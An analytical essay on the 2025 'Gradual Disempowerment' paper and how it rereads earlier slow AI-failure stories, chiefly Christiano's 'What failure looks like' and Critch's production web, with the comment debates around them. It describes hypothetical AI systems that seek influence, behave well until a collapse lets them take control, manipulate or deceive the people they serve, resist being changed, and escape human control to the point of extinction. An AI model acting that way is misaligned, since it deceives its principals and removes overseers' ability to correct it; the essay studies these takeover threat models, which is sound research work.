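# How the 2025 gradual disempowerment literature reread earlier stories of slow AI failure

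## The 2025 paper, the older stories and the terms of the debate

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without a coordinated AI takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and argued that incremental progress in AI could cause this loss and make it permanent. They offered the idea as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system outwits its makers and seizes control. The forerunners they cited include *What failure looks like* (2019), a forum post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how people might lose control of the future.

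A 2025 paper that cites a 2019 post in this way may be reporting what the earlier writer argued or giving the post a new meaning. The difference matters because slow-failure stories can have more than one cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. These stories are accounts of AI catastrophe in which people lose control over years through ordinary use of AI. Better alignment research would prevent the outcome if the AI systems in the story fail to do what their users want, but it might not if competition rewards people for handing control to obedient systems.

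Later writers differ on how the paper relates to earlier stories. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Christiano's post as a picture of misaligned AI and the 2025 paper as "further grounding for this prediction", as if the two made one argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, presents gradual disempowerment as part of a class of scenario that emerged only recently.

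Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud wrote the 2025 paper. They put it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025 and posted its executive summary on LessWrong the same month. LessWrong is a public discussion site on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users of higher standing count for more. Each site keeps its own running total of votes, called karma.

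In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published a version of the paper under a new title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It appeared in the track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new experiments. The authors also revised the abstract. In January they had written that AI might pursue bad outcomes more aggressively "to the extent that" societal systems reward them. In July they dropped the condition and referred to "existing misalignments with human preferences" that AI may amplify. This small edit puts more of the fault in the society that AI enters.

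### The argument in six claims

By "alignment" Kulveit and colleagues mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI systems, and they add that a system aligned in this sense need not be a just one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, respond to human action and broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
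2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' own need for human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for humans, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
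5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if the systems drift together, humans lose any meaningful command of resources or influence over outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument rests on the difference between explicit and implicit alignment. Alignment is explicit when people vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy with some end in view. Implicit alignment needs no such intention. In the paper's example, a consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all work for their own reasons, and the consumer has money to spend mainly because consumers can do useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near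 60% for over a century. Most demand therefore comes from human wants, and most supply from human work. If AI does the work, by default money stops flowing mainly to workers, and household spending loses much of its power to direct production. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

States also need people to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight. "Gradual Disempowerment" follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in holding that this need pushed governments towards more inclusive institutions. Its example of a state that needs its citizens less is the rentier state, which lives largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Where the government taxes little, citizens take less part in politics, and it can spend its income on keeping social elites and the military loyal. A state that lived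 on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would remove a check that even dictators face today, since human forces can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

The rentier state is the nearest thing in the paper to a historical test of implicit alignment, but the test is limited because an oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and judges. The case suggests that a government that needs its citizens less tends to answer to them less, but it doesn't show how far a state would drift if it needed hardly anyone. The authors partly concede this when they observe that even the worst regimes in history relied on humans. They see this as a reason to worry that the old limits on bad government may not hold, but it is equally a reason to be unsure, since there is no past case to check the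 prediction against.

Culture fits the scheme less neatly, because it shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws here on the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and practices compete to spread. One that badly damages the people who hold it tends to disappear when their community loses out to others. Harmful ideologies do survive, but their dependence on human hosts limits the harm they can do. AI systems that create, select and pass on cultural material could keep an idea going even while its human hosts did badly. The paper's early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney became news in 2023 and so entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

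People could lose influence to AI even if nobody wants that to happen. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make its investment and supply decisions faster. AI labour is cheap to copy and avoids many of the rules and taxes on employing people. Governments that keep humans in charge of defence or economic planning may fear falling behind those that do not. People who expect machines to take over a line of work stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this last effect anticipatory disinvestment.

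### How the losses spread and how far they go

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can lobby and advertise in the same way, and use the resulting profits to buy more influence.

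A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose automation removes most wages and the government makes up the loss with payments to citizens. The state gains leverage over the people it set out to protect, because they now depend on it for income and it no longer depends on them for revenue. A government that tried to shield its citizens from harmful AI-made culture could gain similar leverage, since it would need wide powers over what they see and read. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would protect against that, but it would leave the state more exposed to any influence culture had had on their views.

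The same incentives to replace people also act on each system separately, so any one system is less likely to stay sound and help restore the others.

These arguments establish that the channels exist, but not that their harmful effects outweigh their helpful ones, and the paper's own survey of them includes some of each. Governments decide which contracts courts will enforce and who may take part in them, and a cultural stigma can deprive an industry of talent. The paper does not estimate the balance between these forces, so it is plausible that the losses reinforce one another, but the size of the effect is unknown.

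How bad the result would be depends on whether the loss is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep much of what they have, and may even gain, while their share of influence shrinks. Humans could live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income as AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. Growth might hide the change. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. As a cultural example, the authors cite the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists and communities are flourishing while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In politics, elections would continue, but their results would have less and less effect on what the government did.

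In absolute disempowerment, the harsher form, people would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked rich, because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because supplying them was no longer profitable. Culture might become impossible for humans to follow or benefit from, or might actively manipulate them. A state might treat human involvement as an inefficiency or a security risk and remove it.

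The authors regard even relative disempowerment in the economy as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. That is a value judgement, and a comfortable person living in such a world might not share it. The authors write that the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would have fewer means of stopping things from getting worse.

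Both forms concern humanity as a whole. They differ from power concentration, in which a few people keep control and most people lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that existing debate often focuses on power concentration, and asks readers to also consider that AI systems may gain power at the expense of humans generally.

In response to this diagnosis, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues and building faster, more representative democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people have more reason to evade a limit that sacrifices more value, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind the rest. In the longer run they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning keeping human values and agency intact in a whole society of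 interacting people and machines. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. In the lay summary of *Position* they repeat that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

### The older works and two ways to read them

The older works at issue are these, in order of date:

- 2002: Nick Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, a journal article whose catalogue of risks includes the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary development.
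- 2016: Scott Alexander, *Ascended Economy?*, a blog post about algorithm-run companies that trade with one another until humans are irrelevant to most economic activity.
- 17 March 2019: Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like*, a forum post about AI that pursues easily measured goals and AI that seeks influence.
- 2020: Andrew Critch and David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a survey of research directions that asks what existential risks AI development might bring.
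- 31 March 2021: Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a forum post that includes the "production web", a story of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need or serve people.

Comparing the 2025 paper with the older stories requires two terms from alignment research. An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operator wants, though it can still make mistakes. Single-single alignment is the alignment of one AI system with one principal (the person or group it acts for). It does not cover interactions between such pairs. Two rival governments could each have an AI adviser that served it faithfully and still find themselves in an arms race.

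The misalignment reading is that a slow-failure story goes wrong because its AI systems do not pursue what their users want. The structural reading is that competition rewards handing over control, even if each AI does as it is told. Suppose an AI runs a company for its shareholders. The misalignment reading fits if the AI inflates the figures and hides bad news from the shareholders. If it reports honestly, and the shareholders agree to replace the last human managers because every competitor has already done so, the structural reading fits better.

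A rough test is to imagine that every AI system in the story became intent-aligned without any trade-off, and ask whether the ending would change. Kulveit and colleagues expect that their own story could still end badly, since society can drift while each system follows "the local specification of its goals". That wording does not guarantee intent alignment, because a system can follow its specification without doing what its operator intended. For example, an AI told to raise sales may do so by cheating customers whom its operator wanted to treat well.

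*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has a similar gap. It describes disempowerment as possible even if developers keep AI systems from seeking power and scheming, but a system that does neither can still pursue a poor measure of what its user wants. The 2025 paper's remark about designers' intentions is a clearer statement of the structural view. Christiano had attached the opposite condition to his own story in *What failure looks like*, where he called his two problems the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment".

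## What Christiano wrote in 2019

Near the top, *What failure looks like* briefly outlines its two parts and then states the condition about intent alignment. Part I describes a slow decline, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", and Part II describes a sudden breakdown, or "going out with a bang". He offered them as alternatives to the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover and noted that none of the concerns was new.

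Both parts assume that AI improves gradually enough for companies and governments to use it widely before things go badly wrong. If progress were much faster, Christiano expected something closer to the usual picture, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory.

### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep the ones that work, because they soon find out what he does. Helping him decide is much harder because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand what would make the outcome good. The essay gives several similar examples, including that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase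 someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

Machine learning widens the gap because it works by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping whatever scores well, so it helps most with goals that can be measured. Institutions already favour such goals, and Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen that tendency. At present, people do a lot to steer society by thinking and arguing about the future they want. In his story, this human reasoning grows steadily weaker relative to machine reasoning trained by trial and error to pursue simple targets.

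People would try to harness the new power by choosing proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Christiano gives four examples of a proxy and the real goal coming apart:

- Corporations serve consumers, with profit as the measure. Eventually the best ways to raise profit are mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers end up manipulating them into thinking they have had an effect.
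- Police forces reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. In the end they do it by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Later the laws seem that way because people have lost the ability to perceive the problems, and because the stories about where the world is heading have become so convincing.

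For a while people notice these failures, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But fixing the failures eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so it too comes to rely on trial and error and a measurable target. By then, millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, resist any large attempt at reform.

In Christiano's scenario, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem, but its pushes for reform are badly aimed. Intellectuals can't settle whether there is one, because people do get richer for a while and the AI systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano expected serious arguments about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

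### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training searches through many possible policies, which are ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that perform well. If the search finds a policy that understands the world and wants influence for its own purposes, that policy will also perform well, because systems that score well get deployed and trusted. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a policy that simply wants to do the job. When a reader found this circular, Christiano replied in the comments on *What failure looks like* with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. Such a policy could work out that scoring well now will get it paperclips later, and training would select it for its good score.

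Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It might do so often, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies a little at a time, so it might produce a system that roughly does the right thing before any system is clever enough to fake it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

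Influence-seeking systems are hard to get rid of once they exist. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power, and a careless test can make matters worse. Christiano compares efforts to suppress these systems to an immune system. Such efforts work only while the suppressor knows something the influence-seeker doesn't. When AI systems can outthink people, the immune system must be automated too, and its parts come under the same selection for influence.

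Early on, the influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. A few fail openly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money. People deal with these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would justify an expensive response.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano places the danger point where society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. Influence-seeking systems gain by behaving well until that point, but afterward they may gain more by controlling what is left after a collapse. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures. These put other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, and those systems fail too. People are left with powerful influence-seeking systems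 that they can't remove. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find it ignored.

The researcher Richard Ngo doubted this ending. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other. Similarly, every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but nobody expects it. Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario, because he could not tell from it what would make a failure irrecoverable or whether AI would need control of the military. That complaint seems fair, since the post explains why AI systems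 might want to turn on people but gives much less detail on how they would succeed.

### What the wording supports

Christiano's replies in the comments on *What failure looks like* support the misalignment reading more firmly than the post does. Wei Dai listed five further ways in which AI could lead to disaster. Christiano classed three of them, including AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane, as different problems "not related to intent alignment per se". In another of the five, some countries let AI-run companies merge without limit to get ahead of countries that forbid it, until one AI controls a whole economy. Christiano called this a risk factor that would compound the risks he had described. He also repeated the post's condition about intent alignment.

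Dai found the sorting odd because mass propaganda looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure, and merging companies looked like a separate problem from intent alignment. Dai also admitted to first reading "failure" as any failure to prevent AI risk and to missing the condition when it came, partly because of a formatting bug on GreaterWrong, another site that displays LessWrong posts. So early readers could easily miss the sentence on which the misalignment reading most depends.

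Another exchange connects the mechanism in Part I to alignment. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse, since a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing current machine learning, which mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works, and he thought there was "some real sense" in which getting past this requires solving alignment. A commenter called Mau later posted a further clarification from Christiano, who counted catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking and called such power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in.

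*What failure looks like* presents competition mostly as a reason why nobody manages to turn back. States that try to slow down "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This is the kind of trap the structural reading describes, but the AI systems a state would be giving up are already pursuing poor measures of what people want. If intent-aligned systems were available without any competitive disadvantage, a state could switch to them and keep pace.

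A passage in Part II offers more support for the structural reading. Christiano writes that his concern applies whether the reasoning happens in a single computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents", and whether the trial and error is machine training or engineers tinkering with an automated company. His examples of influence-seeking patterns include companies obsessed with growth. Such a company could consist entirely of people and AI systems that do as they are told. Christiano's account doesn't require each part to be disobedient, though he doesn't claim that obedient parts would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

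The four examples in Part I also differ more than the condition suggests. The investors' advisers deceive the people they work for, which is a clear failure of intent alignment. But an AI that captures regulators may be doing exactly what the company's owners want. Likewise, a police chief may want fewer complaints, and a legislator may want to look effective. These systems fail consumers, citizens and voters, who don't operate them. Christiano writes that "we" will construct proxies for what "we" care about. His argument holds together if "we" means society, but if it means whoever instructs an AI, three of the four examples could go wrong with intent-aligned AI.

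Part I is also less gradual than it looks. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that the phrasing led readers to think there were no robot armies seizing control, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano conceded a miscommunication about the end state. He expected a robot takeover even after a Part I failure, perhaps about a year later, because he thought technological change would by then be extremely fast. He had focused on the last period in which people could still have done something, and he agreed that "in that sense Part I is misleading". Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a takeover at any stage, so reading Part I as an early account of it means leaving out the ending Christiano had in mind.

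### How early readers took Part I

The economist Robin Hanson treated the post as a claim about employees who cheat their employers. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) centers on agency rent, the extra benefit that an agent can extract because its employer can't supervise it perfectly. Hanson found it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Christiano seemed to fear that they would grow much faster, leaving people far worse off than without AI, but Hanson saw no support for that. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, replied that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, and that this was a very different question from Hanson's economic one.

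Christiano did not accept Hanson's version. Asked for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, he said he did not think so. He thought AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms, but he saw a problem because people also care about their share of influence over the future. This is close to what the 2025 paper calls relative disempowerment. But Hanson and Armstrong were both discussing agents that fail the people they serve, so their dispute stays within the misalignment reading.

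Jan Kulveit, later the first author of the 2025 paper, also left an early comment on *What failure looks like*. He offered reasons for careful optimism, suggesting that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world, in which case good enough proxies could capture what people care about. This argument, too, is about whether AI systems can have the right goals. Kulveit did not mention competition or people's loss of economic usefulness, which later became central to his account.

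In December 2019 Grue_Slinky, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, asked why anyone should find Part I likely enough to worry about. The first objection was that people generally notice when a new tool is solving the wrong problem, and stop using it there. Grue_Slinky's example was George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he settled for a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of Part I in the machine learning already in use, and asked why measurability should matter more than the technology's other weaknesses, such as its need for large datasets or its trouble with cause and effect.

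Commenters on Grue_Slinky's post replied that Dantzig was free to ignore his computer's advice, whereas the systems in Part I act with some independence. One of them thought the story applied only once AI ran roughly 90% of the economy, a situation with little historical precedent. The same commenter imagined people in such a world leading great lives but having little say over the future, and had found that none of about six other people interested in AI safety pictured it that way. I think the reply about independence is better, because the diet example works only if someone checks the answer before acting on it. Both sides argued about how likely and how harmful bad proxies were, and nobody asked what would happen with AI that did what its users wanted.

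Ben Pace summarized the whole discussion in July 2020, and said under the post that the summary cut the comments to less than a tenth of their length. Pace stated plainly that both scenarios came from failing to solve intent alignment, and that other dangers, such as nations using AI weapons against each other, belonged on a separate list. Pace also renamed the parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action", and contrasted the power-grabbing AI systems of Part II with systems that were just trying to do their jobs very well. Someone who read only that contrast could easily think the systems in Part I were obedient.

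Two months later, Clarke (2020) questioned whether Part I needed misaligned AI at all, which neither Grue_Slinky's critique nor Pace's summary had done. Clarke found Part I the more confusing half and spent about 70 hours on it for *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*. The main text assumes that nobody has a satisfactory solution to intent alignment. In a footnote to that assumption, Clarke worries that Part I "could happen even if we had a satisfactory solution", but leaves the possibility for another time.

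Clarke's main subject was why people would not simply correct course, and the answer was a list of five mechanisms:

1. Competition makes each company or government worse off if it gives up AI alone.
2. People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
3. It is truly unclear whether things are going badly, since the measured results look good.
4. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
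5. The systems themselves oppose being changed.

Clarke described the colonisation of New Zealand as a precedent. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but together the sales were ruinous. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and once they had settled in strength they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The structural reading expects people to lose control in a similar way, through decisions that can each make sense to those who make them. The analogy is imperfect because the British had their own aims from the beginning, much as misaligned AI systems would.

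Clarke's example of a police force trying to improve its own statistics did not involve AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Clarke took these claims from a podcast, so the numbers may be unreliable. Still, the case shows how a bad measure can corrupt a human institution, and it is hard to see how intent-aligned AI would help if the people in charge wanted the flattering figure.

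Readers disagreed about how important competition was. Rohin Shah, who summarised research for the Alignment Newsletter, liked Clarke's post but thought dependency and opposition from the AI systems were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and the other three mechanisms were less important. Vanessa Kosoy saw a tragedy of the commons, in which each actor gains in the short run by deploying powerful general systems that eventually destroy everything people value. Her story strongly emphasised competition, but it was still about misaligned AI, because the systems would be malicious by the end.

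Ngo (2021) gave a full structural reading of Part I in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, published in January 2021. Ngo read it as a warning that competitive pressure would force people to use narrow systems trained on easily measured targets, but thought the pressure was too weak to do that because the biggest technology companies held hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve and governments could punish a company that caused serious harm.

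Christiano replied in the comments that he had not meant to say anything about narrow systems, and that he was "not positing any change in the strength of competition". Instead, AI would widen the gap between how easy it is to pursue measurable goals and unmeasurable ones. Organisations with measurable goals already tend to beat the others, and AI would increase their advantage. Part I therefore relies partly on competition, but does not require it to become stronger than it is today.

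The two then argued about whether a system trained on measurable goals would go on pursuing them in the wider world. Ngo expected it to learn to follow instructions, which would be more useful. He argued that training needs feedback that is quick and easy to collect, but people can use slower, more careful checks to decide whether to keep a system running. A system that had never trained against those checks would not have learned to game them. Christiano answered that the two kinds of feedback differ only in degree, like a human's rating after a week and after a year, and that developers would select for systems that do well on both. He said that what people really care about differs in kind from either, and that a system can learn to look as if it is achieving a goal without learning to achieve it. He thought researchers would most likely find techniques to solve this, but "this is a post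 about what happens if we fail".

Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument. He kept his section on the slow-rolling catastrophe for reference, but added a note that he no longer fully endorsed it and that the competitive reading did not seem to be what Christiano had intended.

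## Critch's 2021 production web and the dispute over its cause

Two months after Ngo's essay, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of slow-failure and fast-failure stories in which he meant competition to be the cause. A multipolar scenario has several powerful actors instead of one. In each story humanity dies out, but no single person, company or machine causes it. Critch had argued in November 2020 that researchers worried about extinction should pay more attention to interactions among many people and many AI systems, but he had given no concrete story of how extinction might happen. The production web was his main attempt to supply one.

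### The story and its variants

Version 1a, which Critch labels "management first", runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and even handle some conflicts.
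2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, which pushes the others to automate more.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together these companies form a production web that can run without input from any company outside it.
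4. One company develops an "engineer assistant" that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most companies in the web, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.
5. People enjoy a great supply of very cheap goods. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.
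6. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can make a legal case against them, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
7. People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
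8. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs first. The original product is a coding assistant, which some companies use to create software that negotiates deals for them. A "manager assistant" comes later and decides what to build next.

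Version 1c gives banks and governments a more active part. Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to do the same or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so it never happens.

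All three versions end with the same depletion of resources. Critch also wrote a much faster version, in which software organisations that broker deals in a digital currency take over much of the economy in about a year. They win people over with free houses, cars and yachts, then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. As in the slower versions, the companies escape human control and humans die out.

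### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch says the versions share a kind of process he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it does not much matter which agent carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may walk at the front and choose the route at different times, but the group still gets to the restaurant.

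Critch adds that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to keep one member away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a harmful RAAP, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society around it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and posts comments as tkgilbert, explained it in terms of markets. To understand this sort of failure, he would look at monopolies, regulation and unions before the actions of any particular firm.

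A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) usually keeps its course because a control loop corrects departures from it, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In the production web, competitive pressure is the control loop. Faster production processes replace slower ones, and those that rely on people are among the slower ones. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks automate or lose their customers to digital currencies. Critch argues that anyone who spots the loop can predict, without knowing these details, that machines will replace people, and can try to weaken the loop.

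That prediction depends on the pressure being strong. A later reviewer who admired *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* still found this part unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back. Ngo had doubted the competitive reading of Christiano's 2019 story for much the same reason.

Critch's other example is a "flash war", in which two countries monitor each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another a human team follows its instructions after receiving false information. Deterrence by threat leads to war in both versions, even when humans are involved.

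### Two explanations of the ending

Critch offers two explanations of how the production web destroys humanity. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents each play a significant part and none is primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to ensure that all of them are sufficiently averse to marginalising or wiping out humans. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to increase output gradually removes humans from control and eventually drives them extinct. This suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

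Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other. He considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary". So although he thought researchers were neglecting the structural side, he was not proposing that it replace concern about AI systems' goals.

The agent-agnostic explanation is a clear example of the structural reading. The agent-focused explanation overlaps only partly with the misalignment reading, because its agents include people and companies as well as AI systems. An AI that is indifferent to human extinction could still be doing what its operator wanted.

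The story contains more misalignment than this balanced summary suggests. Critch writes that each company is loosely "maximizing production" in its industry, but that its "true objectives" are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned to produce good business practices during the early software boom. People eventually realise that the companies have been pursuing "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". Critch never describes an AI disobeying an order, but the companies don't seem obedient if their own boards can't find out whether they are serving or appeasing people.

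### The ascended economy

Critch credits Scott Alexander, among others, as a forerunner. Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without humans. *Ascended Economy?* starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys one of the cars to take a child to soccer practice. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, another algorithm replaces the chief executive, and an automated fund replaces the shareholders. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies, and the economy can grow enormously without serving anyone's purposes.

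The simplest case has only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander doubted that a whole economy would end up like this except by accident. The first companies must sell to humans, the next can sell to those companies, and so on. Every chain of demand should therefore lead back to a person, since nobody has a reason to fund companies that sell only to each other. He thought humans would also remain the ultimate shareholders, however many automated funds stood in between. Still, if a hundred companies separated a mine from its human customers, and each departed slightly from what the next one wanted, what the mine did could end up far from anything a human wanted.

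Alexander also thought that the long-term danger was ultimately a problem of AI goal alignment. Once automated companies were as intelligent as humans, people would have to program ethics into them, and a company told to maximise shareholder value might kill its shareholders in the process. He did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before an economy could form around it.

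*Ascended Economy?* combines automated trade with badly specified goals and doesn't treat the trade alone as enough for disaster. Critch kept the self-contained economy and added that its steps could happen in almost any order and through almost any agents. He also gave competition a larger causal role. Alexander's argument that demand should trace back to people resembled the objection Critch soon faced.

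### The objections from Kosoy and Christiano

Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that the AI systems in the story were misaligned in the usual sense, because the management assistants did not pursue the goals of their own users or owners. She agreed that a world with many AI systems might require extra research, since systems aligned with different people might get stuck in a tragedy of the commons, and safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But she didn't see either problem in the story as Critch told it.

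Critch asked whether she had inferred the misalignment only from the bad outcome or from a misaligned decision by a particular system. If she could name such a decision, he would explain how a system closely aligned with its user could have made it. He also confirmed that he had in mind a tragedy of the commons among AI systems.

Christiano then went through the steps of the story and asked at each one what an aligned company would do:

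- Each company maximises production. Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would have that goal, since they want production only for what it brings them.
- The companies automate and trade with one another. An aligned company would do so too, and at close to maximum efficiency. Christiano wanted to know where it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests.
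- Competition rewards production. He agreed that it would make companies produce and save a great deal, but this doesn't determine what society does with the proceeds.
- The board loses track of what is happening. An aligned chief executive would sit down with the board and explain the situation, and would welcome human help in avoiding a disaster.
- Farmland, water and oxygen run out. The machines are still managing to build factories and supply electricity, so aligned machines should put the same effort into keeping people alive.

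Christiano added that the argument seemed to apply equally to humans trading with each other. Critch agreed and said that humanity was already on a slippery slope, since many people feel that their employers use them for purposes unrelated to their own values. Christiano replied that this shows that the economy serves some people better than others, which is a different complaint from firms failing their shareholders.

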